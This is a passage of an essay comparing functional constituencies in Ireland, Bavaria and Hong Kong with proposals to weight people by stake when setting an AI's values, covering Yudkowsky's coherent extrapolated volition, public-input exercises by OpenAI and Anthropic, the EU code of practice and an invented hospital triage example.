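In 1979, 92.4 per cent of Irish voters approved an amendment that let parliament extend voting for the six graduate seats beyond Trinity College and the National University of Ireland. Parliament did not do so for decades. A University of Limerick lecturer wrote in an RTÉ article that she had a vote because she had studied at the National University, but her own students would not get one.

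The government published a draft scheme for the graduate seats in 2014 but took it no further. The responsible department later said it made no sense to change one part of the Seanad while others were considering the whole chamber. But Manning's group had treated the graduate seats as outside its remit, and the two reforms did not depend on each other.

Tomás Heneghan, a University of Limerick graduate, took the state to court. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled in his favour and set a deadline of 31 May 2025. Parliament passed a law in 2024 under which a single constituency of graduates will elect all six senators at the next general election, and nobody will have more than one graduate vote. By April 2025 the new register had 62,775 names, but only 10,488 belonged to graduates of institutions outside the original two, according to An Coimisiún Toghcháin.

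The law did not change the 43 panel seats. No amendment had promised farmers or nurses a vote for their panel, so they had no similar case to bring.

### Bavaria votes its Senate away

Bavaria's 60 senators came from ten groups. Agriculture and forestry had 11 seats, as did the trade unions, and local authorities had six. Industry and commerce, crafts, co-operatives, religious communities and charities had five each. The liberal professions had four, and universities and academies three.

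A small environmentalist party with no seats in the Landtag, the ÖDP, started the campaign to abolish the Bavarian Senate. Bavarian law lets citizens force a binding vote if a tenth of the electorate signs a petition, and in 1997 the party collected just over that share. It campaigned for a slimmer state. The Senate cost money, could not stop a law and was not elected by the public. The organisations that filled it had plenty of other ways to lobby.

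Defenders replied that the Senate gave expert advice at a modest price, and that farmers, unions and churches could discuss a bill there without following a party line. The Landtag offered voters a competing bill to reform the Senate instead. On 8 February 1998 about 69 per cent voted for abolition, on a turnout of about 40 per cent. Voters also approved a smaller Landtag that day, so some probably wanted fewer politicians rather than an end to sector representation.

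Opponents challenged the result in Bavaria's constitutional court, which upheld the abolition in 1999. The court also ruled that future amendments by popular vote would need support from at least a quarter of the whole electorate. About 28 per cent of the electorate had voted to abolish the Senate (69 per cent of votes on a 40 per cent turnout), so the abolition would also have met the new requirement.

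When Bavaria abolished its Senate, it lost a public place where organised groups had to agree on a common opinion. Ministers can still consult each group separately, but a union then has no occasion to answer the employers, and the public may not hear what either asked for. It is hard to say how much this matters, but it would help to compare the changes ministers made after Senate opinions with those they now make after ordinary consultations.

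### Who made the changes

| Change | Who decided | Part played by the sitting members |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland, 1947: larger panel electorate | Parliament | Senators voted on it but could only have delayed it |
| Hong Kong, 2010: five seats added | Two-thirds of the council, after Beijing agreed | Most functional members voted for it |
| Hong Kong, 2021: the five seats abolished | Beijing | None until the local law |
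| Ireland, 2013: abolition rejected | Voters | Senators passed the bill for a referendum |
| Ireland, 2024: graduate vote widened | Parliament, under a court deadline | Both houses had left it alone for decades |
| Bavaria, 1998: Senate abolished | Voters, after a petition | No power to block it |

When chambers or parliaments made changes on their own initiative, they added voters or seats. The two changes that removed seats came from outside, from Bavaria's voters and China's Standing Committee. Outside forces also ended the corporatist chambers in Germany, Italy and Portugal, with a change of regime or soon after one. Outsiders are not necessarily more democratic, however. Bavaria's voters and the Standing Committee both bypassed the people who stood to lose seats, but only the Bavarian proposal had to win a public argument first.

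Courts helped reformers where the constitution already mentioned a right. In Ireland, they ordered parliament to act on a 1979 constitutional amendment, but in Hong Kong they refused to end corporate voting, which the Basic Law expressly allowed.

### Review dates and who should decide

Hong Kong had several dates for reconsidering how it elected its legislature. The 1984 Green Paper left direct elections to a later review, the Basic Law allowed changes after 2007, and Beijing's decision pointed to 2020. Each date passed without ending the functional seats, because the existing system stayed in place if people failed to agree. A review date should come with a default result that takes effect without agreement, and that default should not favour those who already have seats.

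A law might, for example, create functional seats for 12 years. In the tenth year, an independent body would publish the number of voters on each roll, an estimate of how many people work in each sector without a vote, and a record of which seats were contested and how members voted. In the twelfth year, the public would vote on whether to keep the seats. If the government failed to hold that vote, the seats would become geographical ones.

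One drawback is that a government that disliked an independent chamber could wait for the seats to expire or withhold the money for the vote. Letting a petition force the vote, as in Bavaria, would reduce this risk. So would giving the electoral commission its own budget and the duty to hold the vote on a fixed day.

Sitting members should give evidence but not have the final vote on reform or abolition. Leaving the decision to the other legislators isn't much better, since their parties would expect to win the replacement seats. A referendum avoids both problems, but a majority may care little about a small group that the seats protect. Ireland created its first Seanad partly to represent minorities whom the Dáil would otherwise have left out. One solution is to hold separate votes on seats meant to protect a minority and seats meant to supply expertise, because committees and witnesses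 can more easily replace the second kind.

A referendum on the chamber should offer a detailed reform plan as well as abolition and the status quo. Voters could rank the three options, as Irish voters already rank candidates. Small corrections, such as removing dormant companies from a roll or admitting graduates of a new university, should have their own deadlines, so that nobody can postpone them by promising a larger reform.

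## Defining by stake whose values an AI should follow

Companies that build AI systems have to decide how those systems behave when people want different things. A chatbot that answers questions about euthanasia, or a program that decides which patient a doctor sees first, follows somebody's values even if nobody chose them on purpose. One suggestion is to ask the public. Anyone who does so has to decide, as Hong Kong's officials did in 1984, who belongs to the public and whether everyone in it counts equally. Defining the public by stake means admitting people, or weighting them, by what they stand to gain or lose.

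Saying that an AI should follow the values of "all of humanity" doesn't settle much. According to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), effectively no values are shared by everybody, because people value conflicting things. Values general enough for everyone, such as justice or welfare, are too vague to determine what a machine should do. On this view, aligning an AI means negotiating between groups that disagree, and somebody has to decide who is in each group.

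Some writers want an AI to follow what people would want if they knew more and had longer to think, instead of what they want now. The extrapolation base is the group of people whose values such an AI starts from.

### Why Yudkowsky included everyone

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, made the best-known proposal of this kind in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He imagined an AI powerful enough to shape the whole future. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together, and it would act where those wishes agreed. His later account on the reference website Arbital, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives an example. A friend asks for orange juice, but there is only lemonade in the fridge. You bring lemonade, because your friend would probably ask for it if they knew what was there.

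Yudkowsky wanted the AI to draw on the values of every living human. He called its programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else, and he expected them to be wrong about some moral questions without knowing it. He also wanted to avoid giving people a reason to fight over the system's starting point. If only one country's citizens counted, everyone else would have a reason to stop the project or build a rival.

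He tested the idea by imagining al-Qaeda programmers skilled enough to build such an AI and afraid of ruining the future of Islam. They ask themselves what advice they would give an American atheist in the same position. The atheist would refuse to follow the Qur'an or to count only Muslims' values, so they advise him to include the whole world, and he would advise them to do the same.

This is a good argument for people who want a rule they could defend to their opponents, but it won't persuade someone who just wants to win. Yudkowsky set aside projects run by people who just want to win, and admitted that he did not know whether the remaining, careful projects would still find something to fight over. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) objected that the argument discounts the politics of designing AI. Hong Kong's history supports his objection, since Beijing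 undid Patten's rolls even though they were wider. An inclusive list removes the reason to fight for people who would otherwise be excluded, but not for those who would gain from a narrower list.

Arbital also limits the base to living humans, because dead people and animals cannot withdraw their support from the project, and because the AI will take account of them anyway if the living would want that on reflection. But Yudkowsky includes young children and members of uncontacted tribes, who cannot withdraw support either, partly because they will live in the future the AI shapes. That argument from stake applies even more strongly to people who have not been born yet, whom he leaves out.

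Seth Baum, who studies catastrophic risks, argues in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that choices like this one undermine the idea of simply handing the question to society.

Baum argues that before society can have any say, designers must decide who has standing (whose values count), how to measure those values, and how to combine them. The AI cannot make these decisions itself, because any answer it got by consulting people would depend on whom it consulted. Similarly, American women got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

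Baum's main example is a self-driving car that learns how fast to drive from its passengers. Passengers like quick journeys, while everyone else would prefer less pollution. In one study he cites, a car's programming changed its energy use per mile by 13 per cent. Defining the public as the car's users would produce a different car from defining it as everybody who breathes the air, and neither definition is obviously wrong.

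### Counting some people more than others

An unsigned comment on the Arbital page makes a blunt case against equal weights. If the purpose is to prevent conflict, the commenter argues, each person should get enough influence to have no reason to break away. Equal weights would massively cut the influence of "almost every researcher, investor, and regulator", the people best placed to wreck the plan. The commenter doesn't claim that they deserve more, but sees equal votes per living person as only one option among many. A rich person might propose weights based on current influence, and a parent of many children might want to count future generations.

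Like the argument from business confidence in Hong Kong, this measures people's power to disrupt a project rather than what the project might do to them. A patient with no money or technical skill could lose a great deal because of the project without being able to disrupt it.

Yudkowsky's page goes some way towards the commenter. He worried that most people might, even on reflection, accept a world in which they could create artificial people and hurt them. He therefore suggested giving the project's contributors a check on the result:

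1. The AI works out what everyone alive would want on reflection.
2. It does the same for the contributors alone, weighted by how much they contributed, and they accept or reject the first result as a whole.
3. If they reject it, the AI starts again with everyone, but leaves out whatever in people's reasoning would ignore other people's welfare if it had unchecked power.
4. The contributors vote again. If they still say no, the AI shuts down.

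This works like a second chamber with a veto, whose members qualify by contributing. Someone would have to decide how a year of programming compares with a million dollars, and the page suggests only a rough mixture of work done and work expected. A shutdown would also hurt the contributors less than everyone else, since they could start another project, so they might use the veto tactically. Yudkowsky tells the AI to ignore such tactical thinking, which is a reasonable fix if the AI works exactly as intended.

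*The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026), a working paper on how groups of agents coordinate, gives the clearest statement of a general principle of weighting by stake. It proposes that no agent should be bound by a commitment it did not authorise, "with its standing weighted by its stake in the outcome". Under its formula, a decision is authorised if Σ*s*·*c* ≥ *θ* × Σ*s*, where *s* is an agent's stake, *c* is 1 if the agent consents and 0 if not, and *θ* is the share of the total stake that consenting agents must hold.

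If three people have stakes of 60, 30 and 10 and *θ* is 1, all three must agree, so the person with 10 can block the decision as easily as the person with 60. If *θ* is 0.5, the person with 60 decides alone. The weights therefore make no difference under unanimity, the only version Farzulla counts as his principle. He treats majority thresholds as practical relaxations of it. Under unanimity, it matters only who has a stake, and he warns that a mistake about this can become a mistake about whether people consented. He asks researchers to defend their list of affected people instead of basing it on whatever dataset is convenient. He observed no real acts of consent, so his paper provides no evidence about how weighting by stake would work in practice.

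A milder proposal would still include people according to whether they have a stake, but would not weight their say by its size. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes approaches in which everyone affected by an AI, directly or indirectly, helps to set the limits on its behaviour. It also cites Schuster and Kilov, who object that all the current proposals of this kind use procedures that are not really democratic.

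Another option is to give more weight to the wishes people hold more strongly. Under Yudkowsky's scheme, a strong wish held by 10 per cent of humanity could outweigh a weak and confused one held by 60 per cent, so a small group of vegans might protect animals from a majority that barely cares. Thomas Cederborg found a danger in one way of doing this, in which people bargain knowing that if they fail to agree, a lottery will make one person dictator. Suppose an ordinary dictator would be worth +1 to everybody else, but 1 per cent of people want the rest to suffer, and a dictator from that group would be worth −100. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person, so the cruel 1 per cent could demand almost anything in return for giving up their chance. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the lottery as a starting point.

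### Whom developers and regulators have asked

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people to judge how its models should behave. They lived in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States, and had to be able to read English. Each person ranked four possible answers to between five and 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen. To compare these rankings with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI had one of its models rank the same answers according to the Spec. The model's rankings agreed with the participants' about 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI notes that the model's training on human preferences probably influenced its rankings, so some of the agreement may not come from the Spec.

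Staff then turned the disagreements into proposed changes. Internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. They were less likely to accept changes to the Spec's highest-ranking rules. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant, and it lists this as a limitation. The participants had about as much power as an advisory chamber, but the company published their answers, so outsiders can check what it ignored.

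Anthropic, another AI developer, ran an earlier exercise with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team trained a model on a "constitution", a list of principles that members of the public had helped to write. The team recruited 1,002 American adults through a survey company and chose them to match the population by age, gender, income and region, but the company's tools did not allow matching by race.

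The team excluded people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data. They thought the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But if the filter excluded the same share of people as had not heard of ChatGPT, it would have removed about four adults in ten. Those people had a stake in AI too, for example if an employer used it to sort their job applications.

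Participants submitted 1,127 statements about how an AI should behave and voted on one another's. The team removed duplicates, nonsense and statements it judged irrelevant, which left 275. The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted. Each statement's score was the share of one group that agreed with it, multiplied by the share of the other. The team kept the highest-scoring statements until it had 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at a score of about 0.72.

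A statement supported by 85 per cent of each group would score 0.85 × 0.85, or 0.7225, almost exactly at the cut-off. A statement supported by everybody in the larger group and 70 per cent of the smaller group would score 0.70 and fail, although nearly 90 per cent of all participants agreed with it. This scoring rule works like split voting in Hong Kong, except that nobody drew the groups in advance to suit a sector. It also partly answers the objection in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) that the method is a kind of majority rule, in which most participants' principles govern those who disagreed, because a large minority could block a principle. Users outside the United States, however, had no vote.

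The European Union has come closest to sorting people by stake. Its AI Act of 2024 lets officials invite the providers of general-purpose AI models to take part in drawing up codes of practice, while campaigners, academics and other businesses may "support the process". Nearly 1,000 participants joined the working groups for the first code, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent chairs wrote the text, and nobody held a seat or a vote on behalf of a sector. Campaigners complained that the chairs met separately with the model providers. Those meetings can be defended because the providers would have to carry out the code, but the code also affects the people on whom companies use the models.

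Critics have made a similar complaint about the committee that writes Europe's technical standards for AI. In January 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory classed 55 per cent of the committee's 143 members as coming from companies or consultancies. Defenders can reply that members join through national standards bodies, which cast the final votes, and that drafting a standard takes technical knowledge. But drafting also takes many unpaid days, and a large company can spare staff for that more easily than a patients' charity can.

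| Exercise | Who took part | Who chose what to use |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 US adults who knew of generative AI | Researchers, by a voting formula after moderation |
| EU code of practice, 2024–25 | Nearly 1,000 people, many from organisations | Independent chairs |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 English readers in 19 countries | OpenAI's reviewers |

None of these exercises gave extra votes to people with more at stake, and no developer or regulator appears to have used a stake-defined constituency to set an AI's values. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, found few systems of any kind that combined many people's values, and those were mainly for research. The record of functional constituencies is therefore evidence only about proposals, and only to the extent that those proposals resemble functional constituencies.

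### What carries over

Anyone who wants to weight people by stake has to define stake, share out the weight and check who qualifies. Functional constituencies went wrong at each step, from Tulare Lake's allocation of votes by farmland to the false members on Hong Kong's information technology roll. An AI developer that weighted people by stake would face the same temptations, probably with fewer outsiders watching.

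Defining a public as all adult residents also involves choices, such as whether to count prisoners or recent immigrants, but it leaves far fewer plausible options, and officials can check age and address from existing records. Stake has many reasonable definitions. Baum (2024) warns that designers could work out which of the defensible options favours them and choose an "ethically defensible option for an ethically indefensible reason". A defensible explanation, which most of Hong Kong's business rolls had, therefore doesn't show that a definition was chosen fairly.

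He also lists ways of rigging the process, such as giving standing only to allies or grouping people so that certain values weigh more. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026), which aims to make public input cheaper, similarly warns that the choice of jury, questions and voting rule affects whose values count, and that a democratic appearance could hide an unrepresentative result.

Baum also raises the possibility that if AI systems themselves ever had standing, their owner could gain influence by copying them. A businessman can similarly gain votes by splitting one company into several, but copying an AI system would cost almost nothing.

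Idealising people's values does not repair a bad list of whose values count, because better information removes only the disagreements that come from ignorance. If the owners of private hospitals understood exactly what it is like to wait 12 hours in pain, some would vote differently, and men did eventually vote to enfranchise women. But an owner who knows everything about waiting times may still prefer the profit. If most owners did, an AI that followed the idealised values of 90 owners and ten patients would still act on the owners' preference.

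Supporters of idealisation can reply that people who reflected for long enough would choose to widen the list. Arbital discusses a version of this, in which contributors extrapolate only their own wishes and let those wishes decide whether to include everyone else. This might work if the contributors were decent, but if they weren't, nobody outside the base could do anything about it. Hong Kong's functional members spent years listening to arguments for wider rolls, and Miriam Lau still opposed giving transport workers the vote immediately. This is weak evidence because real legislators are not idealised, but it shows that people can understand an argument against their own seat and still hold on to it.

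### Where a sample differs

The most important difference is that nobody can choose to join a random sample. If the 118 false members on Hong Kong's information technology roll had been among about 260 million American adults, a random sample of 1,002 would have had about a one in 2,200 chance of including any of them.

Real exercises are less secure than this, because survey companies usually recruit from people who have signed up to answer questions. With a panel of 100,000, the organisers could expect to choose one or two of the 118. If all 118 were chosen and took 118 of the 386 places in the smaller of Anthropic's two groups, they could block almost any statement. Support for a statement backed by 90 per cent of genuine participants would fall to about 62 per cent in that group, and the statement's score would drop from 0.81 to 0.56. The security of a small sample with a group veto therefore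 depends heavily on how the organisers recruit people.

Samples can also be biased without cheating. According to OpenAI, some teams in its grant programme for democratic input found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI, and that optimists were more likely to approve of how models behaved. Most teams had serious difficulty recruiting people with little access to digital technology. A survey that reaches mainly people who like a product will tend to endorse it, just as an electorate of taxi owners will tend to endorse higher taxi rents.

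People in a sample also don't have to be delegates. Anthropic's 1,002 adults did not represent any organisation, so no party or employer could punish them for their votes, as could happen to Hong Kong's corporate electors and Ireland's county councillors. The European working groups look more like a functional chamber in this respect, since many participants spoke for organisations that paid for their time.

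Finally, people in a survey sample have no seat to win again, so they have no supporters to reward and no campaign to fund. Bribery like that in the 1940s Seanad is therefore hard to imagine. But participants go home after an hour, without the continuing meetings that Cole relied on, so they cannot complain effectively if the organisers ignore them.

The same company can run every exercise, choose the prompts and decide what to adopt, as Salazar's ministers decided which groups would discuss a bill. OpenAI says it is still investing in ways to collect public feedback, but its participants have no right to another exercise or to a reasoned reply. The organiser would probably be the one to capture such a system, and checking the participants' credentials would not prevent that.

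### Three publics for a triage system

Suppose a town has 100,000 adults, and its hospital is buying an AI to decide the order in which emergency patients see a doctor. The hospital wants to know whether the AI should favor a patient with a long-term illness that the hospital already treats when two patients look equally urgent. The figures in this example are invented.

| Residents | Number | Visits last year | In favour |
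|---|---|---|---|
| People with long-term illnesses | 2,000 | 12,000 | 90% |
| Occasional patients | 28,000 | 28,000 | 40% |
| No visits last year | 70,000 | 0 | 40% |

If the hospital draws a fair sample of residents and gives each person one vote, about 41 per cent will be in favour and the rule will fail. If it weights each vote by the person's visits last year, 55 per cent will be in favour and the rule will pass.

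The hospital could also ask ten representatives of organisations to vote. Three illness charities and two staff unions support the rule, while two hospital managers, two insurers and a town councillor oppose it, so it fails on a tie. If the hospital had listed a charity's local branch separately, the rule would have passed by six votes to five without anyone in the town changing their mind.

There is a case for weighting votes by visits, because a woman who spends six nights a year in the waiting room knows things about it that her neighbours don't, and the decision will affect her more often. But the weights depend on past visits, and many of next year's heart attack patients made none last year, so the people with the most to lose from a badly designed queue may have no vote. Weighting by visits also gives the deciding votes to people who gain directly from moving ahead of others.

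The hospital could hear from the long-term patients without giving them extra weight. It could recruit a sample of 200 long-term patients and 800 other residents of the town. Long-term patients would then make up 20 per cent of the sample but only 2 per cent of the town, so each of their votes would count as 0.1 and everybody else's as 1.225. The expected result would still be 41 per cent, but the other participants could talk to 200 experienced patients before voting. The rule would pass if support among the rest of the town rose from 40 to just over 49 per cent.

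A sample does not suit every part of the decision. Nurses and doctors should have more say over when staff can overrule the system, because they will be with the patient. If one option would clearly cause deaths, the hospital should not put it to a vote. The hospital would still write the question, so before recruiting anyone it should publish the wording, the recruitment method and what it will do if it dislikes the answer.
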